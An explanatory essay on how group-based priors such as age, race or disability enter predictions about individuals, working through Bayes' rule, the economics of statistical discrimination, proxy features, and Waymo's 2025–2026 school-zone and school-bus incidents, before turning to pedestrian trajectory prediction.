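# Using group-based priors to predict other agents in safety-critical settings

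## How a group average enters a prediction about one person

A driver who sees someone standing at the kerb has a second or two to brake in case that person steps out. Many drivers will slow sooner for a small figure in school uniform than for a grown man, because they expect children to step out more often. This prediction about one person rests partly on a belief about a group. Automated vehicles have to make the same guess from camera images, and airport screeners make a comparable one about passengers. A stranger's apparent age, sex, race or disability may help predict what that stranger will do next. Whether a system should use this information when a wrong guess can kill someone is a question for ethics and law. But much of the dispute depends on how a group average enters an estimate about an individual and how quickly its influence fades, so this section starts with the statistics.

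The height and the uniform are *group cues*, visible signs that someone belongs to a group. In other settings, people may declare their membership, for instance on a form. Where the figure is looking, how fast it is moving and how close its feet are to the edge are *individual evidence* because they concern this person now. A school across the road at half past eight in the morning is a *context cue*, a fact about the place and time that would be relevant to predicting anyone standing there. The *group-based prior* is what the driver expects of a child before weighing the individual evidence, and the *posterior* is what the driver expects after weighing it.

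### Bayes' rule at the kerb

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1:99 mean one case in which the person steps out for every 99 in which the person stays put, which is a probability of 1%. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is how common the evidence is among people about to step out divided by how common it is among people who are not. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and does not change the prediction.

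In an invented example, 1 child in 100 at kerbs like this one steps out in front of an approaching car, compared with 1 adult in 1,000. The prior odds are therefore 1:99 for a child and 1:999 for an adult. If the pedestrian turns their shoulders toward the road, a movement with a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds become 5:99 for a child, a probability of about 4.8%, and 5:999 for an adult, or about 0.5%. If the pedestrian instead runs toward the kerb, with a likelihood ratio of 50, the probability is about 34% for a child and 4.8% for an adult. The running adult is about as likely to step out as the child who only turned, because evidence ten times as strong offsets the adult's roughly tenfold lower prior odds.

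A probability is not yet a reason to brake. Braking costs something, in delay, in discomfort and in the chance that the car behind runs into the back of this one. Failing to brake costs nothing if the figure stays put and a great deal if it does not. The sensible rule is to brake when the probability of stepping out, multiplied by the harm that braking would avoid, exceeds the cost of braking. Put the other way round:

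brake when probability > cost of braking ÷ harm avoided

If hitting someone is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for braking is 1%. Under the weak evidence, the child is above the threshold at 4.8% and the adult is below it at 0.5%, so whether the car brakes depends on the group cue. Under the strong evidence, both are above it, so the car brakes whether or not it can tell a child from an adult. This example is simplified. On a real road, the threshold would be far lower if a needless stop meant only a few lost seconds, and a real vehicle can also slow a little without stopping.

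With a 1% threshold, the car brakes for a child on any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1, and for an adult only on evidence with a ratio above about 10. The cue changes the car's decision only when the ratio is between these two values. The width of this band, a factor of ten, is the ratio between the two prior odds, so changing the threshold moves the band but doesn't widen or narrow it. A more cautious car that brakes at 0.1% would rely on the cue when the likelihood ratio is between 0.1 and 1, that is, when the person's behaviour is somewhat reassuring. So two cars with identical beliefs about children and adults can rely on those beliefs in quite different situations.

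A given movement may mean different things depending on who makes it, though the example has so far assumed otherwise. Children run about on pavements for no particular reason, so a run toward the kerb might have a likelihood ratio of 50 for an adult and only 10 for a child. The child's posterior would then be about 9% instead of 34%. Group membership can therefore affect a prediction twice, through the prior and through the likelihood ratio.

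### Phelps's employer

Whether a person will step out is a yes-or-no question, but much of what a vehicle has to estimate is a matter of degree, such as how fast the person will cross. Economists worked out the arithmetic for such estimates half a century ago while studying hiring. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, Phelps (1972) imagined an employer who has no distaste for any group but cannot observe how good an applicant is. Phelps compared this employer to a traveller in a strange town who never dines at the hotel. The traveller will sometimes miss a better dinner, but the rule is rational if finding out about restaurants is expensive and the hotel's is the worse choice at least half the time. Likewise, the employer uses skin colour or sex in place of information that would cost too much to gather. Economists call it *statistical discrimination* when someone treats individuals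 differently because of real or believed differences between group averages, without disliking the group.

The employer does have some individual evidence, a test score. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the model compactly. Write *q* for the applicant's true skill and *y* for the test score, which equals *q* plus a random error *u*. Write α for the average skill in the applicant's group. If skill and error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate of the applicant's skill is a weighted mean:

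estimate = (1 − γ) × α + γ × y

where γ = Var(q) ÷ (Var(q) + Var(u))

Var(*q*) is the variance of true skill within the group, and Var(*u*) is the variance of the test's error. The weight γ is the share of the spread in test scores that reflects real differences between people. If the test is perfect, Var(*u*) is zero, γ is 1, and the group average doesn't affect the prediction. If the test is nearly all noise, γ is close to 0, and everyone's predicted skill is close to the group average, whatever they scored. Less obviously, γ is also small when the members of a group hardly differ from one another, because then most of the variation in scores is error, even on a decent test.

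The same formula works at a crossing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people with walking sticks cross at 1.0 metres per second on average and people without them at 1.4, and that individual speeds within each group have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.2. A vehicle's first reading of a pedestrian's speed has an error with a standard deviation of 0.4, so γ is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2. If a man with a stick appears to be moving at 1.4 metres per second, the best estimate of his speed is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.4, or 1.08, and he would need about 6.5 seconds to cross a road seven metres wide. For a man without a stick and with the same reading, the estimate is 1.4 and the crossing takes five seconds. If the vehicle instead takes sixteen independent readings that average 1.4, the error's standard deviation falls to 0.1, γ rises to 0.8, and the estimate for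 the man with the stick rises to 1.32. The stick now lowers the estimate by only 0.08 metres per second, down from 0.32, although the assumed average for people with sticks has not changed.

Suppose that the man with the stick walks at 1.4 metres per second. The early readings are accurate on average, but the vehicle still estimates his speed at 1.08. Aigner and Cain described the same effect among workers. When one group has a lower average, a member of that group will on average get a lower estimate than an equally skilled member of the other group, even though the estimates are correct for each group as a whole. They called this an "apparent paradox" and explained it by the imperfect information. Their explanation is statistically sound, but the vehicle still predictably underestimates the brisk walker's speed, and whether he has grounds for complaint is a moral question that the formula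 doesn't settle. Phelps did not think the mechanism excused discrimination, which he wrote is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

In the formula, α is the true group average, but an employer or a vehicle has only a belief about it. Aigner and Cain set mistaken beliefs aside because they thought competition would weed out employers who persisted in them. Later economists have been less willing to rely on this argument. In *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025) built a model in which employers may be wrong about a group, and proved that better information about individuals moves pay away from the mistaken belief and toward the truth. One would expect this from the weighted mean, because it multiplies a mistake in α by (1 − γ). If the vehicle believes people with sticks are 0.2 metres per second slower than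 they are, this mistake makes its first estimate 0.16 metres per second too low and its later one only 0.04 too low. Escudé and colleagues also warn that more information does not always narrow the gap between two groups. The conditions under which it must do so are stringent, and when they fail the gap can widen.

The term "statistical discrimination" also covers an idea of Kenneth Arrow's. Phelps credited Arrow with discovering the statistical theory independently, but Arrow's essay *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973) is best known for explaining how a difference between groups might arise. Two groups start out equal, but employers expect less of one, so its members have less reason to acquire skills, and the expectation comes true. Escudé and colleagues treat the work that followed from this idea as a separate literature, about "bad equilibria" rather than inference. For the man at the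 crossing, the relevant difference is that Phelps's vehicle takes the group average as a fact about the world, whereas in Arrow's account the predictions may partly produce the average.

### When one group is harder to read

Two groups with the same average can still be treated differently if the evidence about individuals is noisier for one group. Phelps mentioned this possibility in a paragraph near the end of his paper, and Aigner and Cain made it the focus of theirs. They thought this was the realistic case for black and white workers in the United States, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students.

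A noisier test means a smaller γ, so the estimates for that group stay closer to the average. A high score raises the estimate less for a black applicant than for a white applicant, and a low score lowers it less. Over the whole group, these two effects cancel. Aigner and Cain stressed that if employers pay people what they expect them to produce, the two groups earn the same on average, so the model doesn't explain a wage gap.

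They then found two ways the cancelling can fail. The first is a hiring cutoff. Suppose employers hire only people whose estimated skill is above average, and the test is perfect for white applicants but worthless for black applicants. Half of the white applicants qualify, but no black applicants do, because their estimates all equal the average. The second is risk aversion. An employer who dislikes uncertainty will mark down applicants whose true skill remains uncertain after the test, and a noisier test leaves more uncertainty.

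Aigner and Cain did not think that either the cutoff model or employers' risk aversion explained much about actual wages. They considered the cutoff model better suited to college admissions than to the labour market. They judged pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30 percent too large for risk aversion to explain, because big firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, less risk-averse employers would bid up the wages of underpaid workers, and someone would find it profitable to write a better test. These are mostly arguments about markets, so only the point about better tests carries over to predicting whether a pedestrian will cross, where it is an argument for better sensors.

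The cutoff carries over well to driving, because a braking threshold is a cutoff. Suppose a vehicle uses people's leg movements to predict whether they will enter the road, which gives it no information about wheelchair users. Suppose also that wheelchair users enter the road as often as other adults, 1 time in 1,000, and that the vehicle brakes when its estimate reaches 1%. Its estimate for every wheelchair user stays at 0.1% until the chair is in the road, so it never brakes early for one. It does brake early for other adults when their leg movements give enough warning. Wheelchair users are therefore in more danger than anyone else on the street, even though the vehicle has the right average for them.

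Risk aversion leads an employer to pay less for a worker who is hard to assess, but on a road it can benefit a pedestrian who is hard to predict, because a cautious driver leaves them more room. A vehicle will do this only if its designers make it account for the uncertainty in its estimates. If it acts only on its single best guess of where someone is going, it will treat a vague guess and a precise one alike.

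### What happens when the cue is deleted

Removing the group cue leaves a system with one prior for everybody, which is an average over whoever happens to be on the street. The system can then no longer use that cue to treat a child and an adult, or a man and a woman, differently, but its prior is still based on a group. The law in some fields pushes towards removal by restricting the use of *protected characteristics* such as race and sex.

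If 1 pedestrian in 20 at the kerb is a child, a car that cannot distinguish children from adults has a single prior of 0.145%, the average of 1% for children and 0.1% for adults, weighted by their numbers. After a pedestrian's shoulders turn (likelihood ratio 5), the car's estimate is about 0.7%, whether the pedestrian is a child or an adult. That is fairly close to the true figure for adults, 0.5%, but far from the figure for children, 4.8%, because most of the pedestrians in the average are adults. The car would still pass a simple check of its accuracy, since about 0.7% of the people to whom it assigns 0.7% do step out. Statisticians call this agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies *calibration*. The car's estimates are calibrated overall but not within either group.

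*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) compares two ways of estimating a patient's risk of diabetes, one using only age and body mass index and one that adds race and ethnicity. It reports that the first gives estimates systematically out of line with the actual rates of diabetes in different groups, and that the second avoids these errors. More individual evidence does not necessarily remove them. According to *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), the errors persisted when models that left out race included further facts such as family history.

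The evidence is more mixed for cancer. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compares several models by how well they rank patients, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model without race scored 0.75 overall, ranging from 0.72 for Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients to 0.79 for Black patients, so the largest group did not have the highest score. Adding race as a predictor did not change the overall score. It reduced the differences between groups, partly by lowering the score for Black patients to 0.76, but the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance. Fitting a separate model for each group made the ranking worse for everybody, and worst for the minorities, probably because small groups supply little data to fit a model with. Group information can improve a prediction but still do harm if the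 system relies on it too heavily.

A second reason deletion is not neutral is that other features, called *proxies*, can stand in for the missing one. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a 2026 paper on lending, Sharma, who works at the loan company Upstart, lists postcodes, surnames and occupations as ostensibly neutral facts that can carry the same information as a protected characteristic. Sometimes a single feature is enough, and sometimes it takes several in combination. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) notes that predictive models often learn sensitive attributes indirectly.

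Bayes' rule says how much a proxy reveals. Suppose that 40 in 100 children carry a small rucksack and only 2 in 100 adults do, a likelihood ratio of 20. The prior odds that a pedestrian is a child are 1:19, so with a rucksack they are 20:19, slightly better than even. Suppose also that the rucksack has no bearing on stepping out except through the age of its wearer. A car that has lost the age cue but can still see rucksacks will pick up the connection from its data, and the results, after the same turn of the shoulders, are these:

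| What the car knows besides the movement | Estimated chance of stepping out | Brakes at a 1% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The person is a child | 4.8% | Yes |
| The person is an adult | 0.5% | No |
| Nothing | 0.7% | No |
| The person has a rucksack | 2.7% | Yes |
| The person has no rucksack | 0.6% | No |

After age is deleted, the car relies on rucksacks instead. It still discriminates by age but makes more mistakes, because it brakes for adults who carry a rucksack and fails to brake for the 60 in 100 children who do not.

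Finding the proxies and deleting them as well is hard. Sharma points out that a feature can reveal little about group membership across the whole population but a great deal about a few people. For example, a yes-or-no feature might be "no" for everybody outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. Its correlation with membership over the whole population may be very weak, yet each "yes" identifies a member with certainty. Group size also affects which proxies are caught. If a reviewer flags only features that make membership at least 95% probable, a feature needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to be flagged when the group is half the population, and a ratio of about 614 when the group is 3% of it. Applying the same 95% threshold to every group would thus let through much stronger proxies for small minorities. Sharma proposes fixing the likelihood ratio instead and letting the probability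 vary from group to group.

The greater difficulty is that many proxies are also evidence about the individual. The rucksack predicts stepping out only through its link with age. Walking speed is also linked with age, but it can be used directly to predict when a person will reach the middle of the road. A designer who removed every feature that revealed age would have to remove walking speed, and the car would be worse at avoiding people of all ages. Sharma proposes adjusting such features so that they reveal less about the group while keeping part of their predictive value. That may be a reasonable compromise for a lender, but blurring a pedestrian's speed to conceal age seems a poor idea when the speed itself determines whether the car hits anyone.

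### Protective and burdening use

Deleting group information therefore makes predictions less accurate, but this affects people only when it changes a decision. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* found substantial errors in the estimates that ignored race. It also found that the patients who got the wrong screening recommendation as a result lost relatively little, because their risk was near the threshold for screening, where being screened and not being screened are about equally good.

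At the kerb, suppose a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 unit and a collision as a loss of 100. If the true chance of stepping out is 1.2% and the car wrongly drives on, the expected loss is 1.2 minus the 1 unit saved by not stopping, or 0.2. For the child, whose true chance is 4.8% but whom the car without the cue puts at 0.7%, the expected loss is 3.8. Leaving out a cue therefore does far more harm when the groups differ tenfold than when they differ slightly, so the reassuring result from diabetes screening does not automatically apply to traffic.

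Even with accurate estimates and a common threshold, groups can suffer different errors. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that any two groups will generally differ both in their average risk and in how widely risk varies among their members, so applying a single threshold to calibrated scores generally won't make decisions equally accurate for both. Suppose a car takes age into account and brakes when the estimated chance that a pedestrian will step out reaches 1%. It will stop for every child at the kerb who turns toward the road, although about 95 in 100 of them would have stayed there. It won't stop for any adult who makes the same movement, including the few who then step out.

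Those 95 children are hardly worse off, since the car stopped and the people inside it lost a few seconds. This is *protective use* of a group cue, in which a system uses the cue to take more care of the person it is predicting. A security officer who searches one group of passengers more often because of a belief about attackers may apply the same formula, with the burden of a search in place of the burden of braking. But most of that burden falls on the innocent passenger, and the benefit goes to others. This is *burdening use*, in which a system uses the cue to stop, search, delay or endanger the person it is predicting, usually for somebody else's sake. The threshold formula does not distinguish the two uses, because it adds up burdens and harms without regard to who bears them.

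*Predictably unequal*, a 2020 article on medicine, draws a similar distinction. It calls a prediction "polar" when one end of the scale is plainly better for the person, as when a judge decides between release and prison or a bank decides whether to grant a loan. A prediction that helps a patient choose between two heart operations is "non-polar", because the patient wants an accurate number, whether it is high or low. The article argues that reluctance to use race in medicine comes largely from applying objections to polar predictions to non-polar ones. But *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, published in 2026, describes growing scrutiny of race as a predictor and mounting evidence that its use may worsen health inequalities. The distinction between polar and non-polar predictions also does not quite match the one between protective and burdening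 use. A pedestrian who wants to cross would always rather the car expected a step into the road, so the prediction is polar, yet braking in response protects the pedestrian.

Whether a cue protects people can depend on the mix of people on the street. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 5 is a child instead of 1 in 20. A car without the age cue now has a higher prior for everybody, and after a pedestrian's shoulders turn, its estimate is about 1.4%, so it brakes for children and adults alike. With the age cue, the estimate is 4.8% for children and 0.5% for adults, so the car still brakes for children but no longer brakes for adults. The children are treated as before, and the adults have lost a protection. On the street where 1 pedestrian in 20 was a child, the same cue made the car brake for children, and nobody lost protection. Whether a use is protective therefore depends on what the system would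 have done without the cue, and the answer can differ for two people standing side by side.

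## Children near a school: age as a reason to drive more slowly

In a monthly report quoted in *Google’s Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015), Google said it taught its self-driving cars to "drive more cautiously around children". It explained that children move less predictably than adults and may suddenly dart across the road, and that parked cars easily hide them. In October 2015, Google had children, some in Halloween costumes, stand around its parked cars to give the sensors and software practice at recognising them.

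The project later became the company Waymo, which in 2019 described its approach in similar terms. Waymo wrote that its cars predict what other road users will do from their speed, their trajectory, the road context and the type of road user they are. In one of its examples, a car recognised schoolchildren and took "additional caution".

One of Google's two reasons, that parked cars hide children, is mostly a matter of geometry. A nine-year-old is about 1.3 metres tall, so an ordinary saloon car hides the child completely but leaves an adult's head showing. The other reason, that children dart out more often, is a claim about behaviour, and neither company put a number on it. The invented kerb example assumed that children were ten times as likely as adults to step out. If they were really only twice as likely, the age cue would change the car's decision over only a twofold range of evidence,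 and the car would treat a child and an adult alike in most encounters. A designer therefore needs the figure to know how often the cue will matter. The choice to slow down for children at all depends on it much less, because if Google were wrong about darting, its cars would waste only a few seconds at a time.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the event using footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's cameras. According to its report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into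 24th Street. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked. It hit her near its right headlight, after she had crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its own investigation (PE26001) five days after the collision. The opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the SUV as double-parked and mentions other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's later account describes a queue of cars instead. The SUV blocked the view either way, but a line of cars outside a school at half past eight is also a sign that children are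 about to get out of them.

NHTSA set out to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given, among other things, how close it was to the school during drop-off and "the presence of young pedestrians". The regulator was therefore asking whether Waymo's software had taken too little account of how children are likely to behave.

Neither agency has publicly answered that question. The NTSB said in March that it was still determining the probable cause. A Reuters story of 9 November 2026, which Claims Journal ran as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentioned NHTSA's investigation but reported no outcome. NHTSA had also asked Waymo how it maps school zones and decides what speed applies in them, but the public copy of the company's reply shows no answer, so outsiders can't tell how much the software slows the car near a school.

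Waymo's public defence rests on how fast the car reacted. *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (Waymo, 2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because impact energy rises with the square of speed, a car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy it has at 6 mph. If the model is right, the quick reaction spared her a much worse injury.

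Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, objected to the comparison. He said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of drop-off beforehand or taken another route, and would never have needed a panic stop. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains that Waymo's imaginary human is always attentive, whereas Koopman's slows down before any child runs out because he expects that one might.

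### Stopping distances

Some arithmetic shows how much turns on this. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes bite plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Waymo's post gives neither a reaction time nor a deceleration, so this estimate assumes that the car takes half a second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, it travels 3.8 metres before braking and 4.1 while braking, for a total of 7.9. At 10 mph it travels 2.2 metres before braking and 1.4 while braking, for a total of 3.7 after rounding. Driving about 40% slower therefore cuts the stopping distance by more than half.

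On the same assumptions, a car that has slowed from 17 to 6 mph at the moment of contact must have first detected the girl about 7.4 metres away. It needed only another half a metre to stop. A human driver who hit her at 14 mph would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car, for a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, which is quick for someone taken by surprise. So Waymo's benchmark does not look like a straw man. Here is what happens to the car and to that human driver at three speeds, if the girl appears 7.4 metres ahead:

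| Speed when the girl appears | Car that reacts in 0.5 s | Human who reacts in 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.8 m short | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops 3.7 m short | Stops 2.4 m short |

A human driving at 10 mph does better than the machine at 17 mph, even though the human reacts more slowly. Waymo's comparison starts both drivers at the same speed, so it can only measure reactions. It may well be correct, but it doesn't show whether 17 mph was the right speed there, which is NHTSA's question.

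The 15 mph row is more striking because it hardly depends on the assumptions. Each metre of steady braking takes the same amount off the square of the speed. The real car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, which took off 17² − 6², or 253. Whatever the deceleration was, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car doing 15.9 mph. A slower car also travels less far before it starts to brake, so a different reaction time wouldn't reverse the result. If the car had come upon the girl at the same distance and braked as hard, a reduction of less than 2 mph in its initial speed would probably have prevented the collision.

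The collision took place in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. This may be right, but the inference is weak. If the car detected the girl 7.4 metres before the point of impact, it had already travelled nearly 5 metres past the 15-mph zone, and a car pulling away normally after a turn can go from 15 to 17 mph in that distance. A speed of 17 mph was 8 mph under the limit where the car hit her. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymos keep to the limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have done far more harm. That is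 a fair defence if the car is compared with the average driver, but a weaker one if it is compared with Koopman's careful driver, because the risk of a child running out does not fall where the 15-mph zone ends.

### The child, the other children and the school

Bayes' rule can update a prediction only with evidence, and the Waymo may have had none about the girl until she came out from behind the Suburban. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, asked Waymo to release its video partly to show what the girl was doing before then, Axios reported. If the sensors had detected her getting out of a car, the Waymo had individual evidence it could use earlier. If they hadn't, it could prepare for her only by using what it expected of the place and the people around it, and the only useful thing that expectation could change was the speed at which it arrived.

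NHTSA's phrase about young pedestrians covers three separate sources of information for a car: a child it detects, other children nearby, and a school at drop-off time.

A visible child is a group cue about that child. It is most useful where nothing else gives warning, say on a residential street on a Saturday afternoon. In Santa Monica the cue came too late to be of use, because the girl who mattered was out of sight. (Nor would her height have made much difference. A Suburban is tall enough to hide most adults as well.)

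Children tend to arrive at school together and run to join their friends, so three on the pavement make it more likely that there is a fourth behind the SUV. The car is using the age of the children it can see to predict the existence and behaviour of one it can't. The crossing guard is also evidence of unseen children, because guards work where children cross.

The school at drop-off time is a context cue that a car can use without detecting any people. The Waymo almost certainly had this cue, because it had just let a passenger out at the school's front door at 8:30 on a Friday morning.

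Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an average of 0.05 pedestrians are hidden along an ordinary line of stopped cars, that 1 in 20 of these pedestrians is a child, and that 1 child in 100 and 1 adult in 1,000 will step out in front of an approaching car. The chance of somebody stepping out is then about 0.007% each time a car passes. Outside the school at drop-off, suppose there are two hidden pedestrians on average and half of them are children. The chance is now roughly 1.1% per pass, about 150 times as high. The larger number of pedestrians accounts for a factor of 40, and the higher share of children for a factor of just under 4. Different guesses would give a different split, but the location alone can clearly raise the estimated risk a lot before the software has classified a single face or figure.

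A car that slows for everyone outside a school will slow for a tall twelve-year-old even if it mistakes him for a man. This could still be called an indirect use of age, since the school matters partly because of who goes there, as the rucksack in the earlier example mattered partly because of who carries one. But the car that relied on the rucksack failed to brake for children who didn't carry one. Where the place provides most of the information, using the place seems better than using the person. The age cue is then an addition for streets without a school.

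### The stopped school bus

American traffic law already includes a context cue of this kind. Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, whether or not they can see a child. They can follow the rule without predicting anyone's behaviour, so one might expect it to be easy to program into a computer.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken the law on stopping for school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after one of them, by NHTSA's account, stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side, close to students who were getting off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA in December, explains the cause. The cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other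 road users intend, and cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes computed that they were blocking it and moved off to let it through. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour, and no collisions. Its remedy was to give staying stopped for a school bus priority over moving out of the bus's way.

So a prediction about the bus had overridden a rule meant to protect children. The car had responded to the context cue, but another part of the software could override that response, and an update to a prediction method was enough to make that happen.

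The remedy did not end the incidents. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant answered "No", and the car, which had stayed stopped until then, drove past the extended stop arms. Most of the drivers around the Waymo also passed the bus, four before it and one after.

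In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal, the agency said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix in November 2025. That could be true even if incidents had become rarer, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

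A more drastic use of the context cue would be to keep the cars away altogether. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off students, and NHTSA wrote to the company to ask whether it had done so. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service because it considered its software fixes sufficient. Education Week (2026) reports that a school district has urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop. These drivers are now also using a group-based prior to protect children, with the vehicle's make as the group cue.

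### What the caution costs

Slowing from 17 to 10 mph for 100 metres outside a school adds about nine seconds to a trip. In Santa Monica it would have delayed no passenger, because the car was empty. Suppose instead that the car carries one person and that an hour of delay is as bad as an hour of life lost, which overstates the harm of sitting in traffic. A child who dies at nine loses perhaps 70 years, so slowing down would be worth the delay if it saved one such child in every 240 million passes. With four more people held up in the cars behind, it would have to save one in every 48 million. Whether it does is an empirical question, but the required benefit is very small, and this calculation leaves out nonfatal injuries.

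Harsh braking is a better objection, since a car that stops abruptly may be hit from behind. But this applies to a system that brakes hard only when it sees something child-shaped. A car that slows early because of the school can drop from 17 to 10 mph gently, in about 13 metres, and will need fewer emergency stops afterwards. The risk of harsh braking is therefore a reason to act on the expectation sooner and more smoothly.

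A car that mistakes a short adult for a child gives that adult more room than necessary. A person with dwarfism might find this insulting on learning of it, especially since it would happen on every street, but it puts nobody in danger. Mistaking a tall child for an adult is dangerous because the child loses the extra care. A child whom the software fails to detect at all loses it too, and some detectors miss children more often than adults. The threshold for extra care should therefore be low, so that a reasonable chance that someone is a child is enough.

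The drawback that does weaken the case somewhat is that adults can lose protection once a car tells them apart from children, as they did on the street where 1 pedestrian in 5 was a child. Neither Google's statement nor Waymo's rules this out. Designers can prevent it by starting from a speed that is safe for an unknown pedestrian and using the age cue only to lower that speed. Adults then lose no protection, though the car gives up some efficiency.

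### Why few people object

In the dispute over Santa Monica, NHTSA and Koopman both asked why the car had not been more careful around children, and Waymo advertises such care. Nobody complained that the car should have ignored the girl's age, which is unusual for a practice that treats people differently because of a group average.

Using age as a reason to drive more slowly is acceptable partly because it protects children and partly because childhood is temporary. Every adult once had a claim to the same treatment, so over a lifetime it doesn't benefit one group at another's expense. Equality law in many places permits distinctions by age that it would not permit by race. Saying that a nine-year-old is worse at crossing roads than her mother also doesn't insult her, and adults have long acted on that belief openly, with crossing guards, school zones and stop arms on school buses.

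People accept slower driving near schools in large part because it protects children. A shop camera that follows teenagers because they steal more often than pensioners also relies on a group average about a temporary condition, but teenagers resent it, and many adults would take their side.

Protecting a group is probably not enough to justify using a group-based prior, though. If a car slowed more for Black pedestrians because its data showed them crossing away from marked crossings more often, the extra room would make them safer. Many people would still want to know why the data showed this pattern, and might suspect that the city had built fewer crossings where Black residents live. If so, the car would do better to measure the number of crossings on the street than pedestrians' skin colour.

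## Trajectory models that use visible attributes

A car can slow down outside a school simply because someone might run out, but to turn across a busy crossing it needs a prediction of where each person nearby will be one, two and five seconds from now. Engineers call this *trajectory prediction*. The software has usually tracked a person for a second or more before it makes a prediction, so a label such as "child" or "woman" helps only if it adds information to that tracking. Researchers have found that it often adds little or nothing for people who are already walking, but it can matter for people who have not yet moved.

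### From past positions to future paths

The vehicle first has to detect the road users around it. Cameras or laser scanners do this many times a second, and tracking software links each road user's detections into a path, a list of positions and times. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) uses recordings of 13,599 road users at four junctions in Aachen, Germany. Drones filmed them at 25 frames a second, and each position is accurate to about 10 centimetres.

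The predictor, normally a neural network, takes in the last few seconds of a person's path, usually along with the paths of people nearby, because people swerve round one another. It often also takes in a map of the roads, pavements and crossings. From these it predicts the person's future positions. Someone at a kerb may cross, wait or turn back, so a good predictor gives a probability distribution over possible paths, in practice often a handful of candidates. The planning software then picks a speed and a course that keep the car clear of the likely ones. Engineers train the network by giving it the first part of many recorded paths and adjusting it until its predictions are close to what people did next.

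A much simpler method is to assume that people keep their current speed and direction. Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues (2020) note in *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* that such models are unreliable beyond one second at crossings because they cannot predict a turn.

Two error measures are standard:

average displacement error (ADE) = mean distance between predicted and actual position, over all time steps

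final displacement error (FDE) = the same distance at the last time step only

If a prediction is off by 0.2 metres after one second, 0.4 after two and 0.9 after three, its average displacement error (ADE) is 0.5 metres and its final displacement error (FDE) is 0.9. Many papers let the model predict several paths, often 20, and score only the closest, so a model can do well by scattering its guesses. This scoring also doesn't measure whether the model gave the right path a sensible probability, which a braking decision depends on.

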